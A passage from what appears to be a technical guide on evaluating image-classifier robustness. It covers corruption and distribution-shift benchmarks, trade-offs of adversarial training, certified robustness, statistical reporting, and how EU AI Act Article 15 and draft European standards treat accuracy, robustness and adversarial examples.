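Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply a range of corruptions to ordinary test pictures at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues compared three ways of training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ = 0.1 |
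|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training produced large gains on noise and glass blur but large losses on fog and contrast, although the last row alone suggests that it makes a network more robust to corruption in general. At the highest severity, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% with reduced contrast.

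Some of this loss reflects the adversarially trained network's lower overall accuracy, since it is about eight points worse even in the mildest fog. But its accuracy falls 43 points from the mildest to the thickest fog, compared with 18 for the ordinary network. Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between pixel values, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. That could explain the result, though Ford and colleagues leave the cause open.

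The ImageNet-C tests covered training on noise but not adversarial training, because no suitable robust model was publicly available at the time. The pattern was similar, with noise training raising accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in Gaussian noise but lowering it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% with reduced contrast.

In the same experiments, Ford and colleagues tested the noise-trained network on the strongest Gaussian noise in two ways. It was right on 57% of pictures when they applied the noise in memory, but on only 10% when they used the published JPEG files of the same corruption. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and evaluators should report which one they used.

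### A trade-off through backgrounds

Corruptions such as noise affect both an object and its background, but a move to a new place often changes only the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to this kind of change. The paper divides features into core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which are merely correlated with it in the training data.

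Their argument starts from a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number. The attacker wants to make the squared error as large as possible, and the worst case is

(|error without attack| + ε × ‖θ‖*)²,

where ‖θ‖* is a size of the weights that depends on the attacker's norm. It is the largest single weight for ℓ1 attacks, the Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞. Adversarial training lowers this worst case, so it favours weights for which ‖θ‖* is small.

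Suppose one core feature and three spurious features always have the same value in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ¼ on each of the four, and its predictions on the training data are identical. The damage that an attacker can do is not:

| Attacker's norm | Core feature only | Spread over all four |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | ε/4 |
| ℓ2 | ε | ε/2 |
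| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker has to divide the budget among the features, so relying on the spurious ones makes the model more robust. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weight does not help. Relying on a spurious feature does improve robustness under ℓ∞ if the feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same prediction, and the attacker can shift the output by only ε/3. In each case, the more robust model fails once the spurious features no longer correlate with the label.

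Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, covering two network designs, two norms and five budgets for each norm. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same fraction of ordinary accuracy for all the models. On ObjectNet, the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained ones. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, but ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, which changes how the objects themselves look.

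ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It places objects on backgrounds from pictures of the same class or random pictures, and the loss of accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on a familiar background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than ordinary models. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its initial accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. In Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes, all ten ℓ2-trained models and six of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than ordinary models when the background did not match the bird. The evidence for a trade-off is strong for ℓ2 and mixed for ℓ∞, as the linear model predicts.

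In another experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight colour tint that usually matched the class, red for half of the classes and green for the others. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack on test pictures with the same tint. A model can therefore get higher robust accuracy by using a cue that will disappear in a new environment, and an attack on the ordinary test set will not reveal this.

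Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which the trade-off reverses. Their model has one core and one spurious attribute, and they vary how often the two agree in training and how easily a classifier can separate the classes using each one. To make the problem solvable, they train one classifier, perturb the training data against it and then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They measure accuracy on test data in which the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label.

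When the two attributes almost always agree and the spurious one is easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lower this accuracy. But ℓ∞ perturbations can raise it when the attributes agree only moderately often, or when they almost always agree but the core attribute is easier to separate. Experiments with ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern, again on synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. The separability of the core feature in a real photograph is hard to measure, so an evaluator cannot use the result to predict which case applies. The result is a good reason to test for background reliance directly, as with ImageNet-9, rather than assume that adversarial training has increased it.

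### New hospitals, cameras, regions and weather

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects distribution shifts that arise in real use. Its Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in medical images that differ between hospitals. Its fMoW task uses satellite images that differ in time and region. No norm describes these changes, because several things differ at once and an image from one hospital has no counterpart from another.

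According to Moayeri and colleagues, models trained on ImageNet lose 40–45% of their accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects taken in people's homes. Some of ObjectNet's labels may be wrong, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial loss remains after allowing for this.

An average can also change without any change in the model or in the individual conditions. Suppose a car's sign recogniser has the following accuracies, and the car moves from its home region to a foggier one:

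| Condition | Accuracy | Share of driving at home | Share in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Rain | 92% | 8% | 20% |
| Fog | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| **Average** | | **96.8%** | **89.2%** |

The error rate more than triples, from 3.2% to 10.8%. Nobody could have predicted this from the average at home alone, but someone with the accuracy for each condition could have calculated the new average in advance. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would not have helped, and given the results in fog, choosing a recogniser for its robust accuracy might have increased the error rate further.

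The attributes that Jeon and colleagues use to construct shifts also provide a practical way to list the conditions a system will meet:

1. Write down everything that can vary in use, such as the site, the camera or scanner, the software that processes the picture, the region, the season, the weather, the time of day and the people or objects in view. Staff who work at the site will know of variations that the developers do not.
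2. List the expected values of each attribute and count the training pictures for each. Mark the values that are missing or rare, and those that occur mostly with one label. If nearly all the tumour pictures came from one hospital, for example, the model may have learned to recognise the hospital.
3. Collect real test pictures for every value, starting with the marked ones. Keep whole sites, cameras or time periods out of the training data, because random splitting puts pictures from the same camera on both sides and hides the shift. Use simulated fog or noise where real pictures are too rare, and label those results as simulated.
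4. Test each value separately and then in combination. Four kinds of weather, three light levels, three cameras and five regions give 180 combinations, which is usually too many. Covering every pair of values at least once takes at least 20 combinations, to which the evaluator can add any that look dangerous.
5. Report the accuracy and the number of pictures for each condition, the worst condition, and an average weighted by how often each condition occurs in use.
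6. Decide beforehand what accuracy is acceptable. If a condition falls short, exclude it from the intended use, arrange for a person to take over, or collect more training data and test again on new pictures.

The number of pictures limits how precisely each test can measure accuracy. With 400 independent pictures and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about three points in either direction, and with 100 pictures it is about six.

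The number of hospitals matters more than the number of pictures for a claim about hospitals in general. Suppose a model scores 95%, 93%, 92%, 90% and 70% at five new hospitals. The average is 88%, but a standard 95% interval for the average over all such hospitals runs from about 75% to the maximum of 100%, even if each hospital supplied thousands of pictures. The 70% is worth reporting separately, since the next hospital may resemble that one.

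### Proofs over learned shifts

A verifier can cover some natural changes if somebody describes them mathematically. Nobody can write a simple formula for all the ways that snow might cover a street sign, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a neural network learn the description. This network, the generator, takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed version of the picture. The perturbation set is everything that it can produce while z stays within a radius r:

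S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z × σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}.

μ(x) and σ(x) are the average and spread of the change the generator predicts for that picture. Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier and treat the two as one network with input z, so the question becomes the same as for an ordinary certificate.

Generators usually end in S-shaped functions, which most verifiers could handle only roughly. Wu and colleagues enclose each of these functions between straight lines and run the verifier Marabou. If Marabou returns a counterexample that exists only because the lines are too loose, they tighten the lines around that point and run Marabou again.

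The table shows how many of 100 pictures they certified for ordinarily trained classifiers.

| Data and learned shift | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For shear, which slants a digit sideways, doubling the radius cut the number of certificates from 76 to 4. The radius is a distance in the generator's input space, not an angle or an amount of slant. How much change a given radius allows depends on the generator and the picture, so a radius of 0.1 is not equally severe for shear and fog. As with other verifiers, a picture without a certificate may still be stable.

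Adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST images altered by a learned shift, but much less than training on the shift itself. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 71.6% of the generated images, compared with 79.5% for one trained adversarially with PGD and 96.5% for one trained on examples of the shift. If an evaluator can name the expected change, training the model for that change is more effective than relying on ℓp robustness to carry over.

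The proof covers only what the generator can produce, so a certificate does not cover wet snow if the generator has never learned it. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend checking each counterexample to see whether the classifier failed or the generator made an unrealistic picture. Scale is another limit. As Brix and colleagues describe, the 2024 verification competition included the shear task, but with MNIST digits, which are far simpler than the scans or street scenes for which such a proof would be most valuable.

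### Whether tiny-change attacks are the realistic threat

Gilmer and colleagues use natural failures to question the security case for small-perturbation research. A stop sign can blow over or be missing, and a pedestrian may wear a shirt with a road sign printed on it. A self-driving car has to stay safe in all of these cases, so its designers cannot rely on the sign recogniser being right. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a recogniser that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs is not obviously an improvement.

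Whether a robust recogniser makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary one depends on how often signs are attacked. Suppose the ordinary recogniser misses 1% of unaltered signs and every attacked one, while the robust recogniser misses 5% of unaltered signs and half of the attacked ones. The robust recogniser then makes fewer mistakes only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of all signs. This calculation counts every mistake equally, but an attacker would choose the junction where a mistake does the most harm.

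Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other common examples. A malware writer can rewrite or encrypt the program and has no reason to start from a random existing one and change only a few features. Someone trying to get past a face recogniser and a human guard would do better with a good disguise than with a subtle pattern. Gilmer and colleagues also inferred from well over fifty papers that researchers nearly always assume the same attacker, who receives a random input and may change it within a norm limit. They found that hardly any of these papers discuss a real system at length.

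There are several answers to this. Carlini and colleagues defend small limits as a minimum that a secure model should meet. Taori and colleagues call adversarial examples a real security problem and say that the weak link with natural shift is no reason to stop studying them. Gilmer and colleagues themselves direct the criticism only at work that claims to improve security, and they accept that a less noticeable attack can have advantages, since it may stay in use longer and is easier to deny. They argue that an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will use a visible one.

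The photograph protection that Xu and colleagues study is a more realistic case than the stop sign, because its users want their pictures to look unchanged. But even they can accept faint noise, so invisibility is a strong preference rather than a strict requirement.

Ford and colleagues argue instead that a model that makes mistakes in random noise is not secure, because an attacker does not need a sophisticated method to find an error. On that view, an operator should first test ordinary corruptions and expected conditions, where failures matter whether or not anyone attacks. An operator who plausibly faces an attacker then needs a second test based on what that attacker can do, which good results in rain and fog cannot replace.

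## Reading and reporting the result

### Current scores

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, gives these scores for the most robust model in each of four RobustBench rankings.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
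| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

The newest model in the rankings dates from 2024, so the rankings may omit better ones. *VanillaBench* states in one figure caption that every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but its text and tables give an average of 87.49%.

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds on the true values. All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. Removing these variations can flatten the gradients that attacks follow, so results from adaptive attacks are also worth checking.

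The ImageNet score is higher than the CIFAR-100 score, but the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large, so the two scores don't show which task is harder to train a robust model for.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but rarely the accuracy an ordinary model would achieve on the same task. *VanillaBench* calculates the difference for all 186 models, using several kinds of ordinary model as the baseline. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

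| Ranking | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

On ImageNet, changing the baseline from the best ordinary model to the median one nearly halves the gap. Neither baseline isolates the effect of robust training. The best ordinary model, CoCa, was trained on billions of additional pictures, and the ranking used to calculate the median includes models trained on only one or a few examples of each class. *VanillaBench* also has a baseline for models without extra training data, but its best ImageNet score is 91.0%, the same as CoCa's, so the filter seems not to have excluded CoCa.

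Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but *VanillaBench* found scores for ordinary models of exactly the same design for only 90 robust models. For another 94, it used a related design. For example, the most robust ℓ2 model is a WideResNet with 70 layers, and it is compared with a narrower one with 40. The robust model scores 0.17 points higher than that network, which makes it look as if robustness did not lower the score, but 3.99 points lower than the best ordinary model.

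The CIFAR-100 comparison appears to contain an error. *VanillaBench* reports that the top model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, is 20.21 points behind its stand-in. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the same mistake affects other models, the average gap of 17.47 points is too large. The average gap of 13.96 points for exact matches is safer to use, although it covers only ten models.

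Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture can still mislead if the two were trained differently. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* uses ordinary networks trained with the original recipe from the software library torchvision. That recipe gives ResNet-50 an accuracy of about 76.1%, while torchvision's newer one gives about 80.9%. Using the newer recipe would widen the accuracy gap between the ordinary and robust ResNet-50 by almost five points. An evaluator can avoid these problems by training an ordinary version of the same network on the same data, tuning it equally carefully, and testing both on the same pictures.

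When accuracy is high, percentage points can make a robust model's drop in accuracy look small. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on them.

### Why one budget is not enough

Redgrave and Czajka tested each of their models at four budgets. Their training method, SIP-AT, uses adversarial examples that leave the parts of a picture most important for recognising it unchanged. During testing, the attacker could change every pixel. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs.

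| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
| SIP-AT | 86.07 | 81.26 | 75.73 | 63.04 | 36.50 |

SIP-AT is better than standard adversarial training on clean pictures and at 1/255, almost equal at 2/255, and nine points worse at 8/255. A paper that reported only one budget could therefore present either method as more robust.

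Which part of the table matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a claim about changes that people miss, the results at 1/255 are more relevant than those at 8/255, because observers in the same study almost always missed the smaller change and usually noticed the larger one. If the attacker can use visible noise, the results favour standard adversarial training.

The ranking also depends on the network. On the smaller ResNet-18, SIP-AT was ahead at every budget and scored 35.10% at 8/255, compared with 28.40% for standard adversarial training. But the ResNet-18 baseline may have been poorly tuned, because standard adversarial training scored 17 points higher on the WideResNet, while PART, another method in the study, scored about the same on both networks.

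A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, shows where such rankings change. It can also separate models that score about the same at the usual budget. Ordinary networks, for example, all score close to zero at 8/255 but may differ at smaller budgets.

If an evaluator builds the curve from separate attacks at each budget, every failure found at a small budget must also count at the larger ones. Otherwise the curve can rise as the budget grows, which true robust accuracy cannot do. For example, Redgrave and Czajka report robust accuracy of 0.00% at 2/255 and 0.01% at 4/255 for an ordinary bird classifier, so the attack at 4/255 must have missed a few failures.

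The curve should include the budget tested on observers and, for comparison with other papers, the customary budget. It should also include a budget large enough to reduce accuracy to chance, to check that the attack works.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A score also depends on which pictures happen to be in the test set. For a share p measured on n independent pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is

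±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A result of 75.28% on 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of ±0.85 points. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 pictures, so a result of 62.12% there has a margin of ±1.34 points. A quick test on 1,000 pictures that gives 75% has a margin of ±2.7 points.

The margin of error describes how much the score would vary between test sets of the same size drawn from the same source. It doesn't account for failures that the attack missed, which would lower the true score, or for data from a different source. The top score in a ranking is also likely to be slightly too high, because when 98 models are ranked on the same 10,000 pictures, the order depends partly on luck.

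Suppose a second CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 74.68%, or 0.6 points less than the leader. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of ±1.2 points for the difference, which suggests that the test cannot separate the models. But both models saw the same originals, and many of those were easy or hard for both. Only the pictures on which exactly one model fails contribute to the difference. If the first model alone is right on b pictures and the second alone on c, the difference and its margin are

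(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The same difference of 0.6 points can then be strong or weak evidence:

| Only the first model right | Only the second model right | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 120 | 0.3 to 0.9 points |
| 1,030 | 970 | −0.3 to 1.5 points |

If only the first model is right on 180 pictures and only the second is right on 120, the first is very probably better on pictures of this kind. If the counts are 1,030 and 970, the lead is still 60 pictures, but the models fail on quite different pictures and the lead could be chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the published percentages, so evaluators should publish the result for each picture. They should also attack both models equally hard, because the calculation can't correct for a weaker attack on one of them.

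A claim about a training method also requires several trained models, because two runs of the same method produce different networks. Redgrave and Czajka report 45.52% ± 0.62 for standard adversarial training at 8/255. The ± describes variation over five runs, all tested on the same pictures, so it excludes the sampling error of about one point. Someone using one particular trained model needs only the sampling error.

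### What a report must state

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides a robustness claim into two parts: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and which changes the system must withstand. A report needs to specify both so that readers have a definite claim to test. The table shows the entries a full report needs, using an invented road-sign recogniser as an example.

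| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The top class stays correct for every permitted version of the picture |
| Distance and bound | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 on a 0-to-1 scale, 64 × 64 colour pictures |
| Human evidence | 60 untrained observers, forced choice beside the original, 54% correct, upper 95% limit 58%; display size and viewing time attached |
| Label screening | Judges saw 300 failures and 300 successes; two failures were invalid, and a new search found valid ones for both originals |
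| Attacker | Any wrong answer counts; full knowledge of the model and its input filter |
| Attacks and checks | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the filter; doubling the steps lowered the score by 0.1 points; accuracy reached zero at a large ε |
| Robust accuracy | At most 71.2% (± 0.9) on 10,000 pictures; 84.0% at 1/255, 45.5% at 4/255 and 12.3% at 8/255 |
| Certified share | 38.0%, with the verifier's name, version and time limit |
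| Clean baseline | 95.1%; the same network with ordinary training reaches 97.4% |
| Shift tests | 93% at new sites and 81% in fog, the worst condition, with the number of pictures for each |

The evaluator can claim from these entries that the recogniser is correct and stable on between 38.0% and 71.2% of the test pictures for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. The gap between those bounds is the 33.2% of pictures that neither attacks nor proofs could decide. The human evidence supports the claim that untrained observers find the tested changes hard to see under those viewing conditions, but it does not support the same claim about an engineer who enlarges the picture.

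If an item is missing, the report should give the reason. For instance, the network may be too large for the available verifiers. From the entry "certified share: not measured", readers can see that the score is based only on attacks. Omitting the row could suggest that the evaluator did not need a proof.

Robust accuracy is also not always the right property to report, because it counts missed detections and false alarms equally. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should keep out harmful videos even if it blocks some harmless ones. The operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A report on the video filter should therefore state separately how many harmful videos it still blocks under attack.

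### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's *Article 15* applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. It treats three subjects separately:

- **Accuracy:** The provider must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness:** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in itself or in its environment. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can contribute to this.
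- **Cybersecurity:** The system must be resilient when outsiders exploit its weaknesses to change its outputs. The provider's measures must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The Act therefore covers what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, while changes in conditions, such as fog or a new scanner, fit better under robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the article the same way in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A provider may need the attack results for one part of the compliance file and the shift tests for another.

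The Act's description of adversarial examples has no size limit and does not require the change to be hard to see. A conspicuous sticker on a road sign would count if someone designed it to cause a mistake. A good score at 8/255 can support a provider's case, but many of the inputs the article covers remain untested.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It calls for the European Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

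The requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them and gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

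A system on the market before the date the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These guidelines could add detail without changing the law.

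### The state of the draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to specify what the Act leaves open. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has published for this purpose in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency, though many documents still name it as the future standard for accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), has the original title, "Accuracy and robustness", and a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". The German institute's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN), still has the old title above a summary about transparency.

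Robustness has moved to a new Part 5 of the series and accuracy to a new Part 4. According to DIN, work on both projects began on 4 August 2026, and the project pages list no drafts. The non-binding guide on robustness from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 under its old title, but that document contains no perturbation budget.

Work on adversarial examples is further along in a separate draft, prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, include it in their *Artificial intelligence* series as the cybersecurity standard for Article 15. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but the definition gives no size or distance measure. The draft has clauses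 on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and documentation. Under its introduction, the appropriate level of security depends on the system's purpose and circumstances, and providers may use alternative measures if they can justify them.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the Act's, because the Act does not require the perturbation to be small. A provider who tested only small changes could satisfy the draft's definition and still miss an attack that the Act covers. The draft separately defines model evasion with no size limit, and a careful evaluator should test for that too.

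### Who should set the bound

A single legal limit, such as 8/255 for all images, would make results comparable and prevent providers from choosing a convenient one. But it would be far too loose for a CT scan viewed at high contrast, and it would not apply to text. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. The brief recommends general requirements that guide providers in defining metrics suited to a system's use and risks.

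Providers know their systems best, but they benefit from choosing a small ε because it raises their scores. Redgrave and Czajka's SIP-AT network has a robust accuracy of 36.50% at ε = 8/255 and 81.26% at ε = 1/255. A provider free to choose ε after the test could more than double the reported score without changing the model. Fixing ε beforehand and publishing the full curve of accuracy against ε would make this much harder.

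Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to set common principles and terms, and standards for each field to list the relevant input changes and suitable tests. They also propose a shared collection of methods that providers can add to between official updates. To show why fields need their own standards, they compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. One study used adversarial attacks to test a kidney-cancer classifier, and the other used X-rays from another country to test a tuberculosis classifier.

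In this comparison, researchers chose different tests for similar systems, but each system may also have needed the test it didn't get. A tuberculosis classifier can be given manipulated images, and a kidney-cancer classifier can be given images from a new scanner. A list of required tests for the whole field would help because it could include both.

The strongest practical objection to separate standards for radiology, hiring and road traffic is that they would take more time. The EU has already postponed the high-risk requirements partly because general standards were late. Meanwhile, a general standard could set the test procedure and leave the value of ε open. It could require providers to justify ε before testing, report results at several values of ε, and support any claim that changes are invisible by measuring what the relevant observers notice. Standards for each field could add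 minimum values of ε once enough of these measurements exist.

For security, the bound should come from an analysis of what attackers can do, supported by evidence from past incidents where possible. The system's operator and independent security testers are better placed to supply this analysis than a panel of observers. Someone other than the provider should check the chosen bound, since the provider gains from a lenient one.

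Experiments can show which input changes people don't notice and how often a model fails under them, but the pass mark, or how many failures are acceptable, has to be decided separately. It depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether a person or another system would catch it. For high-risk uses, regulators should set the minimum after hearing from the people who would bear the consequences, and providers can choose a stricter standard.
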